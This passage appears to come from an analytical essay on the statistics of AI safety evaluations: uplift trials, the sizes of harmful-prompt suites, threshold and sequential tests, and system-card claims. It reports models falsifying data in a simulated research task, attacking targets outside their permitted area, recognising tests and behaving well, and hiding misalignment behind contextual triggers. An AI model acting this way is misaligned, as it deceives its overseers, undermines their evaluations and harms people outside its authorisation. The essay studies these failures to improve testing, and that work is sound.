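The trial ruled out the effect it was designed to find when that effect is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a ratio. The planned gain was 21.6 points, and the 95 percent interval for the observed difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. The planned ratio was 2.15 (40.4 divided by 18.8), which is inside the interval for the observed ratio, 0.24 to 2.62.

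The absolute rate may be more useful than either for judging danger. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true completion rate with AI was probably below 13 percent. Most of these novices, with these models and eight weeks, would therefore have failed with or without help. A fivefold improvement from AI is very unlikely, but a doubling or no improvement is still possible.

The result also applies to people who were still learning to use the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube their most helpful resource. People who practice more might gain more, although participants who used the models heavily in this trial didn't do noticeably better at cell culture. On the other hand, the laboratory gave everyone equipment and materials that a real novice would have to obtain.

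### The smaller trials in system cards

AI developers run their own uplift trials before releasing models, usually with far fewer people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) collects the published trials and expresses each result as a ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. The last row of the table adds a later trial.

| Model and task | People per group | Ratio | Significant |
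|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model, research questions | 25 | 1.15 | no |
| Claude Opus 4, written plan | 8 to 10 | 2.5 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, written plan | 8 to 10 | 1.7 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology plan | not given | 1.97 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, virology plan | not given | about 2.5 | not given |

The group sizes in the second and third rows come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which describes participants spending up to two days on a plan that outside graders then scored. The institute found no comparable trial at six other developers.

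A trial with eight people per group can reach significance where the 153-person trial did not, because it gives each person a score instead of a pass or fail. Even so, a t-test on groups this small has 80 percent power only if AI raises the average score by about 1.5 standard deviations. With 25 people per group, as in OpenAI's trial, an increase of about 0.8 standard deviations is enough.

Vaccaro and colleagues' table gives the ratios without intervals, but the intervals can be estimated. If each group had nine people and individual scores varied by 60 percent of the group's average, the intervals would be about 1.4 to 4.6 for Opus 4 and 0.9 to 3.1 for Sonnet 4. These assumptions fit the pattern of significant and insignificant results. The intervals overlap so much that the trial gives little reason to think Opus 4 helped people more than Sonnet 4 did, even though only one of the two results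 was significant.

The Opus 4 trial was part of the evidence behind Anthropic's decision to activate its third level of safety protections for that model. Anthropic described the decision as a precaution, made because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop weapons. This is a reasonable use of a small trial. An interval that reaches 4.6 can't rule out a large effect, which also makes it a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

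Anthropic ran the virology trial for Opus 4.5 with the next level of protections in mind. By April 2026, when it published the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, the company was running two uplift trials. In the virology trial, the control group scored 0.27 on average and the group with the strongest form of AI help scored 0.68, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes, describes the participants in such trials as biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise. In the second trial, none of them produced a plan that expert graders considered both credible and greatly improved by the model. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

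The most recent such judgment is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. The company considers the model able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but still short of CB-2, a view it holds "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the conclusion but objects that it rests mainly on people probing the model and judging its advice, possibly with fewer than ten experts in all and only three for chemical weapons. If three out of three experts find a model inadequate, the share of similar experts who would agree could still be as low as 37 percent.

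Trials on a computer can include more people, but the number of answers can overstate the amount of independent evidence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background completed many written tasks over two months, while 47 people with a scientific background typically completed a single programming task each. If ten people answer 50 questions each and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the 500 answers have an effective sample size of about 46.

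Computer-based trials and written plans also leave out the hands-on work. Active Site's participants had models that beat experts on several biology tests, but nearly all the participants failed to complete the sequence. A ratio of 2.5 for a written plan therefore can't be taken as the ratio for laboratory work.

### Sizing a trial for the effect that matters

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioral research, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They propose that researchers decide on the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, then recruit enough people to detect it with 95 percent power. If the result is not significant, they say researchers should run an equivalence test before claiming that a model is safe.

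The proposal's example of a worrying effect is a fivefold improvement, and that number matters more than anything else in the proposal. If the starting rate is Active Site's 6.6 percent, a trial with 95 percent power and, again, a two-sided 5 percent test needs the following number of people.

| Smallest effect of concern | Rate with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 33% | 57 |
| Threefold | 19.8% | 168 |
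| Twofold | 13.2% | 530 |
| One and a half times | 9.9% | 1,804 |

Active Site's trial was large enough if only a fivefold effect matters, but much too small if a doubling matters. Its interval ends at 2.62, which supports the claim that the true ratio was below five, or even below three, but not that it was below two. A trial would need about 640 people per group to have 95 percent power to show that the ratio is below two when AI really makes no difference.

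A fivefold increase may not be the right limit. If a thousand people attempted something terrible and one percent succeeded unaided, doubling their success rate would add ten successes. The harm depends on the number of attempts and the starting rate as well as the ratio, which is an argument for setting the limit in percentage points or expected harm.

Another problem is that the ratio becomes infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. When successes are rare, this would often be a false alarm. If the true completion rate were 1 percent in both groups, a trial the size of Active Site's would have no successes without AI and at least one with it about a quarter of the time.

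### A year of work and four new models

The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for over a year, according to one of its organizers, writing for METR. At the same average cost per participant, a trial of 640 people would cost about $8 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because, he says, most of the costs are fixed. He considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. He also notes that leading biology benchmarks have cost between $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build.

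Time is harder to get, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. By then, even a precise result would have been about models that companies had already replaced. Making the trial four times as large would narrow the interval, but recruiting the extra people could delay the result further.

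METR's writer therefore proposes separate trials about twice a year instead of one for each release. Developers would keep using quick benchmarks for individual models, and the trials would check whether the benchmarks still predicted how much models help people. Several models could share one control group, since adding a model adds little expense once the participants are there. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose fitting a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. But fitting that formula requires data from many past trials. If each one is as imprecise as Active Site's, a handful will not be enough to show which benchmarks predict uplift.

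Stronger models may make these trials more informative, because more people will succeed. METR's example of a larger future effect is AI help that raises completion by 15 percentage points, from 6.6 to 21.6 percent. A trial would need about 84 people per group to detect that effect with 80 percent power. Hong and colleagues also suggest longer trials and larger pilot studies, so that future planners don't have to guess the completion rate.

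Running trials after release is only acceptable if a company can still act on the result. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten the safeguards a few months later. METR's writer thinks a somewhat higher risk may be tolerable in the meantime if misuse is unlikely. He rules out waiting until after release for trials of models whose release is irreversible, or where the possible harm between trials is too great. He also wants companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since developing good ones can take months.

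## Safety tests in which no harm appears: what a clean result proves

In many safety tests of AI models, the tester sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited lists, has 520 requests. If the model refuses them all, the upper bound on its true rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent at 95 percent confidence, close to what the 3/n rule gives.

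The bound applies only to harmful requests like those on the list. Suppose a model answers 10 million requests a day and one in a thousand is of that kind. The clean result is compatible with up to 57 harmful answers a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about 30,000 clean runs. Showing that the true rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million.

### How much a clean result should change the odds

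The bound doesn't tell a tester how much more to trust the model after a clean result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, works this out with a likelihood ratio. The tester picks two harm rates, p₁, which would be too high, and p₀, which would be acceptable. A model with harm rate p gives n harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, if the runs are independent. Dividing this probability for the high rate by the same probability for the acceptable rate gives

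[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

The tester multiplies the prior odds that the model has the high rate by the likelihood ratio. A ratio near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, and a ratio near 0 nearly rules out the high rate.

In a test of 520 prompts, a model with a high harm rate of 0.1 percent has a 59 percent chance of a clean result, and a model with an acceptable rate of 0.05 percent has a 77 percent chance. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so if the two rates were equally likely before the test, a clean result lowers the probability of the high rate only from 50 to 44 percent. If the two rates are instead 1 and 0.5 percent, the ratio is 0.07, and a clean result lowers that probability from 50 to 7 percent.

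The table shows how many prompts a model must answer, all harmlessly, to support each kind of claim. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the high rate because safety reports often claim a 50 percent reduction.

| Claim | High rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the high rate fall twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| High rate ruled out at 95 percent confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
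| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row uses the ordinary confidence standard and ignores the acceptable rate. A model with a harm rate of 1 percent would produce no harm on 299 prompts 5 percent of the time, but even a model with a rate of 0.5 percent would do so only 22 percent of the time. A clean result therefore lowers the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one only about 4.5-fold.

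How far the odds of danger must fall depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the odds start out even, they must fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts for a high rate of 1 percent and about 92,000 for 0.01 percent. A developer who starts with odds of ten to one against danger needs only a tenfold fall, which takes about half as many prompts. Two people who agree on the arithmetic can therefore disagree about whether a test was large enough, because they start with different odds or weigh the mistakes differently.

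Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical limit. A clean result on that many prompts can't halve the odds of the high rate if that rate is below about one in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger prompt lists and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Kaur writes in the preprint that at a harm rate of 1 percent, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single harmful answer. This is easy to misread, because both results favor the lower rate: a model with a 1 percent rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers. A single harmful answer in 520 counts against the model only if the high rate is below about 0.27 percent. If the high rate is 0.01 percent, a single harmful answer nearly doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3 percent.

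### The audit of eight test suites

Kaur also checked whether eight widely used test suites are large enough for such claims. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1 percent. A model with a 0.1 percent harm rate would show no harm 73 percent of the time on StrongREJECT (313 prompts), 59 percent on AdvBench and 12 percent on the largest suite, SafetyBench (2,100 prompts).

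Comparing two models takes many more prompts than showing that one model's harm rate is low. If one model's harm rate is 1 percent and the other's is 0.5 percent, the suites have between 15 and 59 percent power to detect the difference. AdvBench has 23 percent power, and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, has 19 percent. A one-sided test would need 3,679 prompts per model to reach 80 percent power. A suite that can show a model's harm rate is below 1 percent can therefore be much too small to show that a new version has halved that rate.

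The audit calculated power from the size of each suite and assumed harm rates, without testing any models, so it can't show which suite is best at provoking harmful answers. The suites with the lowest and highest power don't count harmful answers. XSTest, with 250 prompts, measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The conclusion about rare harms doesn't depend on these details, because a few thousand prompts are too few to rule out a harm rate of one in 10,000, whatever their content.

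### Testing against a threshold, and stopping early

A developer who has set a danger threshold can test whether a model's success rate falls below it. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi listed by the machine learning conference ICML, uses a one-sided test. The tester assumes that the model's true success rate at a dangerous task is at least as high as the threshold, and clears the model only if it succeeds so few times that the result would be unlikely under that assumption.

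For a threshold of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, the tester can clear the model after 299 runs without a success, 473 runs with at most one or 628 with at most two. As with detectors, the longer plans reject fewer good systems. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent would pass the 299-run plan 74 percent of the time and the 628-run plan 97 percent.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose sequential testing, in which the tester checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. They use the sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s and updates the same likelihood ratio that Kaur uses. They report that this test needs up to 40 percent fewer runs on average when the capability is truly absent.

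Suppose the threshold is 1 percent, and the tester wants to clear models with a true rate of 0.1 percent while keeping the chance of each kind of mistake at about 5 percent. Each failure multiplies the odds of danger by 0.991, and each success multiplies them by 10. The tester clears the model when the odds have fallen 19-fold and rejects it when they have risen 19-fold. If no success occurs, the test ends after 326 runs. If one success occurs before then and no other follows, it ends after 581. For a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent, the test takes about 415 runs on average, a third fewer than the 628 in the fixed plan.

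Even with early stopping, clearing a model takes at least 299 clean runs, because any rule that required fewer would clear a model with a true harm rate of 1 percent more than 5 percent of the time. Sequential testing can reject a dangerous model quickly, and it needs fewer runs than plans that tolerate a few harmful results. It doesn't make very low thresholds practical, because a threshold of one in a million still requires about 3 million clean runs.

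Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities at once. If a model reaches the threshold on ten of them, ten independent tests at 95 percent confidence would wrongly clear at least one 40 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 percent error by ten, which raises the number of clean runs required per capability from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also consider the Simes correction, which is less strict. It compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.5 percent, the second smallest with 1 percent, and so on up to 5 percent. In its basic form, it can show only that the model falls below the threshold on at least one of the ten capabilities.

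A developer who claims only that the model has none of the ten capabilities doesn't need a correction. That claim requires all ten tests to find nothing, and if the model has one of the capabilities, the test for it will detect it at least 95 percent of the time. The correction matters when people will rely on each of the ten results separately.

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values. They are right about uplift trials, where the null hypothesis is that the model makes no difference, so a stricter standard makes danger harder to detect. In a threshold test, the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, and the same correction makes the model harder to clear.

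Bukkapatnam and Karuturi write that several widely cited evaluations found no dangerous capability but were underpowered for the thresholds implied by policy claims about them. Their abstract does not name the evaluations.

### One success against many failures

As with the cyber ranges, a single genuine success is enough to show that a model has a capability. The tester should be able to reproduce it, because the scorer may have made a mistake or the model may have cheated. Kaur expresses the strength of this evidence as a likelihood ratio. If a procedure would yield a reproduced finding by mistake one time in 20, such a finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 20.

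A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of what a model can do than a successful one. A model that succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts would fail 520 times in a row 99.5 percent of the time, almost as often as a model that can never succeed. Failures also bound the success rate only for the prompts, tools and computing budget that the tester used. With a better prompt, the true rate would be different. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists upper limits on a model's capabilities among the things that evaluations cannot establish.

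A failed attempt to get harmful help from a model is more informative if the tester knows how often the method succeeds against a model that has the capability. Kaur recommends measuring this on a reference model known to have it, called a positive control. Suppose a team of experts can get harmful help from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails with a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed prompt list would need about 4,400 clean runs to lower the odds as much if dangerous models produced harm in 0.1 percent of runs and acceptable ones in 0.05 percent.

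Even if the team succeeds with 90 percent of dangerous models, its failure lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by only a third if it also succeeds with 85 percent of acceptable ones. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones would be hard to get. To show that a method works at least 90 percent of the time, the team would need 29 successes in 29 independent attempts on models known to be dangerous. Each attempt is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last answer, has made one attempt. Kaur writes that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed against them.

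### Near-duplicates and unfamiliar requests

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, and on most lists they are not. Authors often write prompts from a limited number of templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. In one of Kaur's examples, the results within each family of 25 similar prompts have a correlation of 0.1. The usual formula then gives 520 prompts an effective sample size of about 153.

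Kaur calls this formula a rough approximation here and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate, drawn from a common distribution. Under that model, a clean result on the 520 prompts gives an upper bound of about 1.2 percent instead of 0.57 percent. If all the prompts in a family always had the same result, the 520 prompts would be equivalent to only about 21 independent runs, and the bound would be 13 percent.

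The prompts may also differ from what people ask in practice. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary users, whose requests would probably differ from harmful ones even if the benchmarks were realistic. A better test would compare the benchmarks with requests from people who want to cause harm, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

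Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A clean result for one wording is therefore weak evidence about another.

More runs help only if they include the kinds of requests that matter. Suppose one kind makes up a tenth of harmful requests in real use but only a thousandth of the pool the tester draws prompts from. A random sample of 520 prompts then has a 59 percent chance of containing none of that kind. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study the general problem in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* and show that the number of runs needed to certify a model for several environments at once depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

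### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave well because it has recognized the test. Extra runs can't correct for this, since the model may make the same choice in all of them. Suppose there is a probability s that a dangerous model would recognize the test and answer every prompt harmlessly. The probability of a clean result from a dangerous model is then

s + (1 − s)(1 − p₁)^n

As the tester adds prompts, only the second term shrinks toward zero. If s is 20 percent, a clean result can lower the odds of danger at most fivefold, whether the test has 5,000 prompts or 5 million. A hundredfold fall would require s to be below 1 percent. Kaur makes the same point using information theory. If a model adopts a single policy for the whole test, the tester can learn no more from all the runs together than from knowing that policy.

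Positive controls can also mislead when the new model recognizes tests but the reference model doesn't, because the tester will then overestimate the method's chance of detecting harmful behavior in the new model.

A test can miss bad behavior even if the model does not recognize that it is being tested. Training a model on narrowly bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. X-Risk Daily's *AI safety mitigations can hide dangerous behaviour behind contextual triggers, study finds* (2026) reports that researchers found three common remedies could hide this behavior from standard evaluations while leaving it intact behind certain contextual cues. Adding more runs to a test that lacks those cues will not reveal the behavior.

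Estimating s is the difficult part. A tester can lower s by making test prompts look like real requests or by taking them from records of past use, but no formula gives the size of the reduction. The estimate is therefore a judgment about the model, and for a very long test it may matter more than the number of runs.

### Reaching rarer events

Testers can learn more from each prompt by estimating the probability of a harmful answer than by recording only whether one appeared. The simplest way to estimate it is to send the same prompt many times. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT to five fairly small, openly available models. They compared one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

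| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models had refused most of the requests at first, but they still had a small probability of complying. An automatic judge scored the answers, and with this many answers, its errors also matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to 63 percent of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least for Olmo's answers.

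Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers more likely. They then sampled k answers from the unsafe version and corrected for the change:

estimated harm rate = (1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

A tester can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version of it and weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in five. Out of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000. With 500 answers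 from the original model, the tester would see no harm 95 percent of the time.

Angell and colleagues report that this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is a weak check for the rarest harms because a single harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The method also requires access to the model's internals and token probabilities, which outside testers often lack. If the unsafe version almost never gives some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will usually be too low.

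Importance sampling measures the risk of requests the tester already has. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict the risk of requests that nobody has sent yet. They estimate the probability that each test request elicits the harmful behavior, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the highest value expected among many more requests.

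One way to forecast rare harms is to assume that the negative logarithm of the highest harm probability among the requests falls as a power of the number of requests. For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a harm probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in requests then halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would probably have seen only refusals.

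The forecasts are useful but rough. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of up to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Because Jones and colleagues' method uses only ten values, chance variation in the test set has a large effect. In the example above, if the value for 1,000 requests had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 would have been about 1 percent instead of 10 percent.

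In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses responses that give the same information in other words. Their forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, and they acknowledge that checking forecasts at such a scale would be prohibitively expensive. They also assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test set, although attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it.

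Another option is to search for the worst case, by optimizing prompts until the model misbehaves or by training it to reveal what it can do. A search can find failures that random sampling would never reach, but Jones and colleagues note that it can also mislead. It may find an input so strange that no user would ever send it, or miss a real danger because it explored the wrong kind of input or stopped too soon. A search that finds nothing means little without a positive control to show that it would have found a failure if there were one.

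Jones and colleagues suggest continuing their measurements after release and using the highest harm probability seen so far as a warning of how close the model is to a failure. The requests would come from real users, which would reduce the problem of unrepresentative prompts, and the extrapolation would be shorter. But the developer would already have released the model on weaker evidence.

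## What AI release documents say about the number of runs

Parts of the documents that inform AI releases have the same shortfall that GAO found in the portal report. A system card is the document in which an AI developer reports a model's evaluations at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) draws some conclusions from a few dozen tasks without giving an interval, and it treats statistically insignificant differences as a sign that models perform alike. But most of the important gaps between Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol are too large to be due to chance, and OpenAI often states a test's limits beside the result. Several of Anthropic's cards from mid-2026 rely on the claim that one model is no more capable than another, which takes many runs to establish. These documents come from only two companies, and other developers may do better or worse.

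### The tests behind the decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a High and a Critical level in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). For many tests, OpenAI also sets an "indicative threshold", a score that informs the decision but does not settle it.

| Test in the Astra card | Tasks or runs | Interval in the text | Sol's score in the text | Threshold | Conclusion |
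|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | 322, 108, 60 and 156 questions | No | No | Passed on three of four | Treat as High |
| Biology, Critical | Four prediction tasks | No | Yes | Not reached on any | Not Critical |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Many, including 22 internal targets and 226 outside challenges | No | Yes | Passed | Critical, with stronger safeguards |
| AI self-improvement, High | Several, including 41 research bugs | No | No | Not reached | Not High |
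| Flagged actions in simulated coding | 54,218 tasks per model | No | Yes | None | Evidence of better alignment |
| Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Not given | Yes | Yes | None | Evidence of robustness |

The intervals and p-values below come from applying standard formulas to OpenAI's figures, with each question counted as one independent run unless stated otherwise.

The biology tests were large enough for the decision OpenAI made. Astra answered 55.8 percent of the 322 virology questions correctly, with an interval of about 50 to 61 percent, and the threshold was 31 percent. On 108 questions about published laboratory protocols, it scored 45.4 percent with refusals counted as correct. The interval of about 36 to 55 percent includes the threshold of 54 percent, so Astra may not be below it. On 60 questions about practical know-how, it scored 63 percent, or 90 percent with refusals counted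 as correct, and the threshold was 80 percent. OpenAI used the higher figure because a model that refuses may still know the answer.

OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High", and a borderline result on one test did not affect that conclusion. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, passed only two of the four thresholds and received the same classification.

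The thresholds have sampling error too. For the 156 questions, the threshold is the score of the 80th-percentile expert in a group of 12. Even the best of 12 randomly chosen experts has a 7 percent chance of scoring below the true 80th percentile, and asking the model more questions would not reduce that chance. OpenAI set the threshold for three of the four Critical tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it called the choice difficult.

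The number of tasks matters most in tests of AI self-improvement. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, or 78.05 percent, which OpenAI described as "still being below our indicative threshold for High capability". The confidence interval runs from 62 to 89 percent, and the text doesn't give the threshold. If the threshold was 90 percent, a model at the threshold would fix 32 or fewer bugs only 2 percent of the time. If it was 85 percent, such a model would do so 15 percent of the time, and the result would be weak evidence that Astra is below the threshold.

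Besides testing Astra on the bugs, OpenAI tested whether it could write efficient code for OpenAI's hardware, speed up the training of a small language model and improve existing models. OpenAI noted that success on a small training run doesn't show that a model could design and operate one of the largest. That is a sound argument against a high rating, but it is based on judgment about the tasks rather than on the scores.

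### Astra against Sol

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and the evidence that it is more capable than Sol is strong. On 22 internal challenges to break out of restricted software environments or exploit related programs, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one (p = 0.4 percent). Irregular, a security company, gave both models 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a million tests. On ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once and Sol six, a difference that is not significant by itself.

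OpenAI chose the stricter classification for Astra on mixed evidence. A model can meet the definition of Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In OpenAI's own laboratory, Astra broke into a widely used browser and an operating system, which proves the ability for only those two systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, though its true success rate on such challenges could still be as high as 35 percent.

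In one test of behavior, OpenAI replayed the same 54,218 coding tasks with Astra and Sol and used an automatic monitor to flag serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without approval. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. As in the laboratory trial with nine successes, the precision depends on the number of events, and this test produced only 107 flags. Astra had 53 percent fewer flags, with an interval of about 30 to 69 percent, so OpenAI's summary, "roughly half as many flags", is fair. For GPT-6 Sol, the same kind of test gave 42 flags against 66 for its predecessor. OpenAI reported this as 36 percent fewer, but the interval runs from about 6 to 57 percent. Without the intervals, a reader can't tell how much weaker the second result is.

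Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, sensibly used more runs for the model that falsified data less often. In a simulated research task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. A hundred runs are plenty for a rate near 36 percent. With only a hundred runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification and might have reported that it never happens.

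Even so, Apollo drew almost no conclusion about Astra's character. In 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on the setting, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days. Apollo said the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The portal report, by contrast, drew firm conclusions from five runs.

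SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether the models could help someone get past DNA suppliers' safety screening. According to the card, a version of Astra trained not to refuse "achieved a new high", scoring 0.728 against Sol's 0.726. The text gives neither the number of tasks nor an interval, and a gap of 0.002 is hardly worth reporting without them. In another SecureBio test, which asked agents to reproduce published biological AI models, Astra reached 83 percent of the original performance and Sol 69 percent, averaged over six tasks. A simple count of wins would give a p-value of 3 percent if Astra led on all six tasks and 22 percent if it led on five.

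### Zero failures and missing differences

After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model very hard hacking problems and plants an easier target outside the permitted area. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't state the number of runs, but it reports another result for Astra on this test as 0.2 percent, which requires at least 400 runs. If 400 runs were independent and all free of attacks, the upper bound on Astra's attack rate would be about 0.75 percent. But the test planted only two kinds of service, so the effective sample size is probably smaller.

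OpenAI cautioned that a zero rate "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings", and on 9 September, six days after publication, it expanded the system card's discussion of such limits. The launch post was less careful, though far more people read launch posts than system cards. In it, OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model" and cited what appears to be the same test, with rates of 48 percent for Sol and 0 percent for Astra.

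In the card's appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, OpenAI reports a misalignment rate of "0.00%" across 151 tasks in which the agents were given misleading hints. The two decimal places are false precision. They suggest a rate below one in 10,000, but the upper bound for 151 runs with no misalignment is 2 percent.

In another test, dots received 16,600 malicious emails in 100 batches of 166, and none succeeded. If the emails were independent runs, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.02 percent. But the agent that read each batch may have stayed suspicious after the first few emails. If all the emails in a batch would always have had the same result, there were only 100 independent runs, and the bound is 3 percent. The correct bound is somewhere between the two, and OpenAI could narrow it down by reporting how results vary from batch to batch.

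The appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, is the closest match to the portal report. OpenAI wrote that the models "perform comparably" to their predecessors on simulated conversations about mental health, and that the differences were not statistically significant. The appendix gives neither the number of conversations nor the power of the test. If one model responds safely 95 percent of the time and another 90 percent, the second gives twice as many unsafe responses. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power takes about 435 independent responses per model. With 100 per model, the test would miss it about three times in four. An equivalence test with a stated margin would have either supported the claim or shown that the data could not support it.

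OpenAI also decided that Luna didn't need separate testing for Critical biological capability because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. If the two models were equally capable, Luna would score lower on all four about one time in 16 by chance, and more often if the results were correlated. Luna is OpenAI's fastest and cheapest model of that generation, so the conclusion is probably right, but the support for it comes mostly from what people already know about small models rather than from the four scores.

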